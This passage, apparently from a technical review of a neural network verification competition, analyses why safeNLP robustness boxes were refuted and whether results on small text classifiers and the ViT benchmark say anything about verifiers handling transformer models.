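The 662 refuted boxes are failures of the classifiers rather than the verifiers. Each of these boxes, 61 per cent of the total, contains at least one vector that gets the negative label, even though both networks had adversarial training on such regions. The published totals combine the two datasets, which probably conceals a large difference between them. *NLP Verification* reports a similar experiment in which 16 per cent of the R-U-A-Robot regions and 71 per cent of the Medical regions were verified after adversarial training.

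A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces, so no user could trigger the error, or it may be the embedding of one of the enclosed sentences. In that earlier experiment, the adversarially trained R-U-A-Robot classifier misclassified 5 per cent of altered sentences. If each box enclosed 16 of them and the errors were independent, 56 per cent of the boxes would contain a misclassified sentence. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster around the same originals. Running the classifier on the enclosed sentences would take seconds and show whether any are misclassified, which is much more informative for a developer than the refutation alone.

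Some refutations may reflect correct classifications, because a box also fails if the classifier correctly gives the negative label to a Vicuna rephrasing that has lost the original question's meaning.

### How far the results extend to other text models

BERT-base has roughly 26,000 times as many parameters as a safeNLP classifier. The safeNLP networks have only one hidden layer, so loose bounds cannot build up from layer to layer, and the queries leave out the encoder. The benchmark is therefore a set of small numerical problems derived from sentences, and solving all of them does not show whether a verifier can handle attention layers.

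The closest test in the same competition, the ViT benchmark, uses images. It has two vision transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, far fewer than language models usually have. With 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT reported proofs of all 200 and received no penalty. But the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, and it warns that the remaining queries may not expose an unsound tool. The score therefore doesn't show whether ACT found a much better method for these networks or some of its proofs are wrong.
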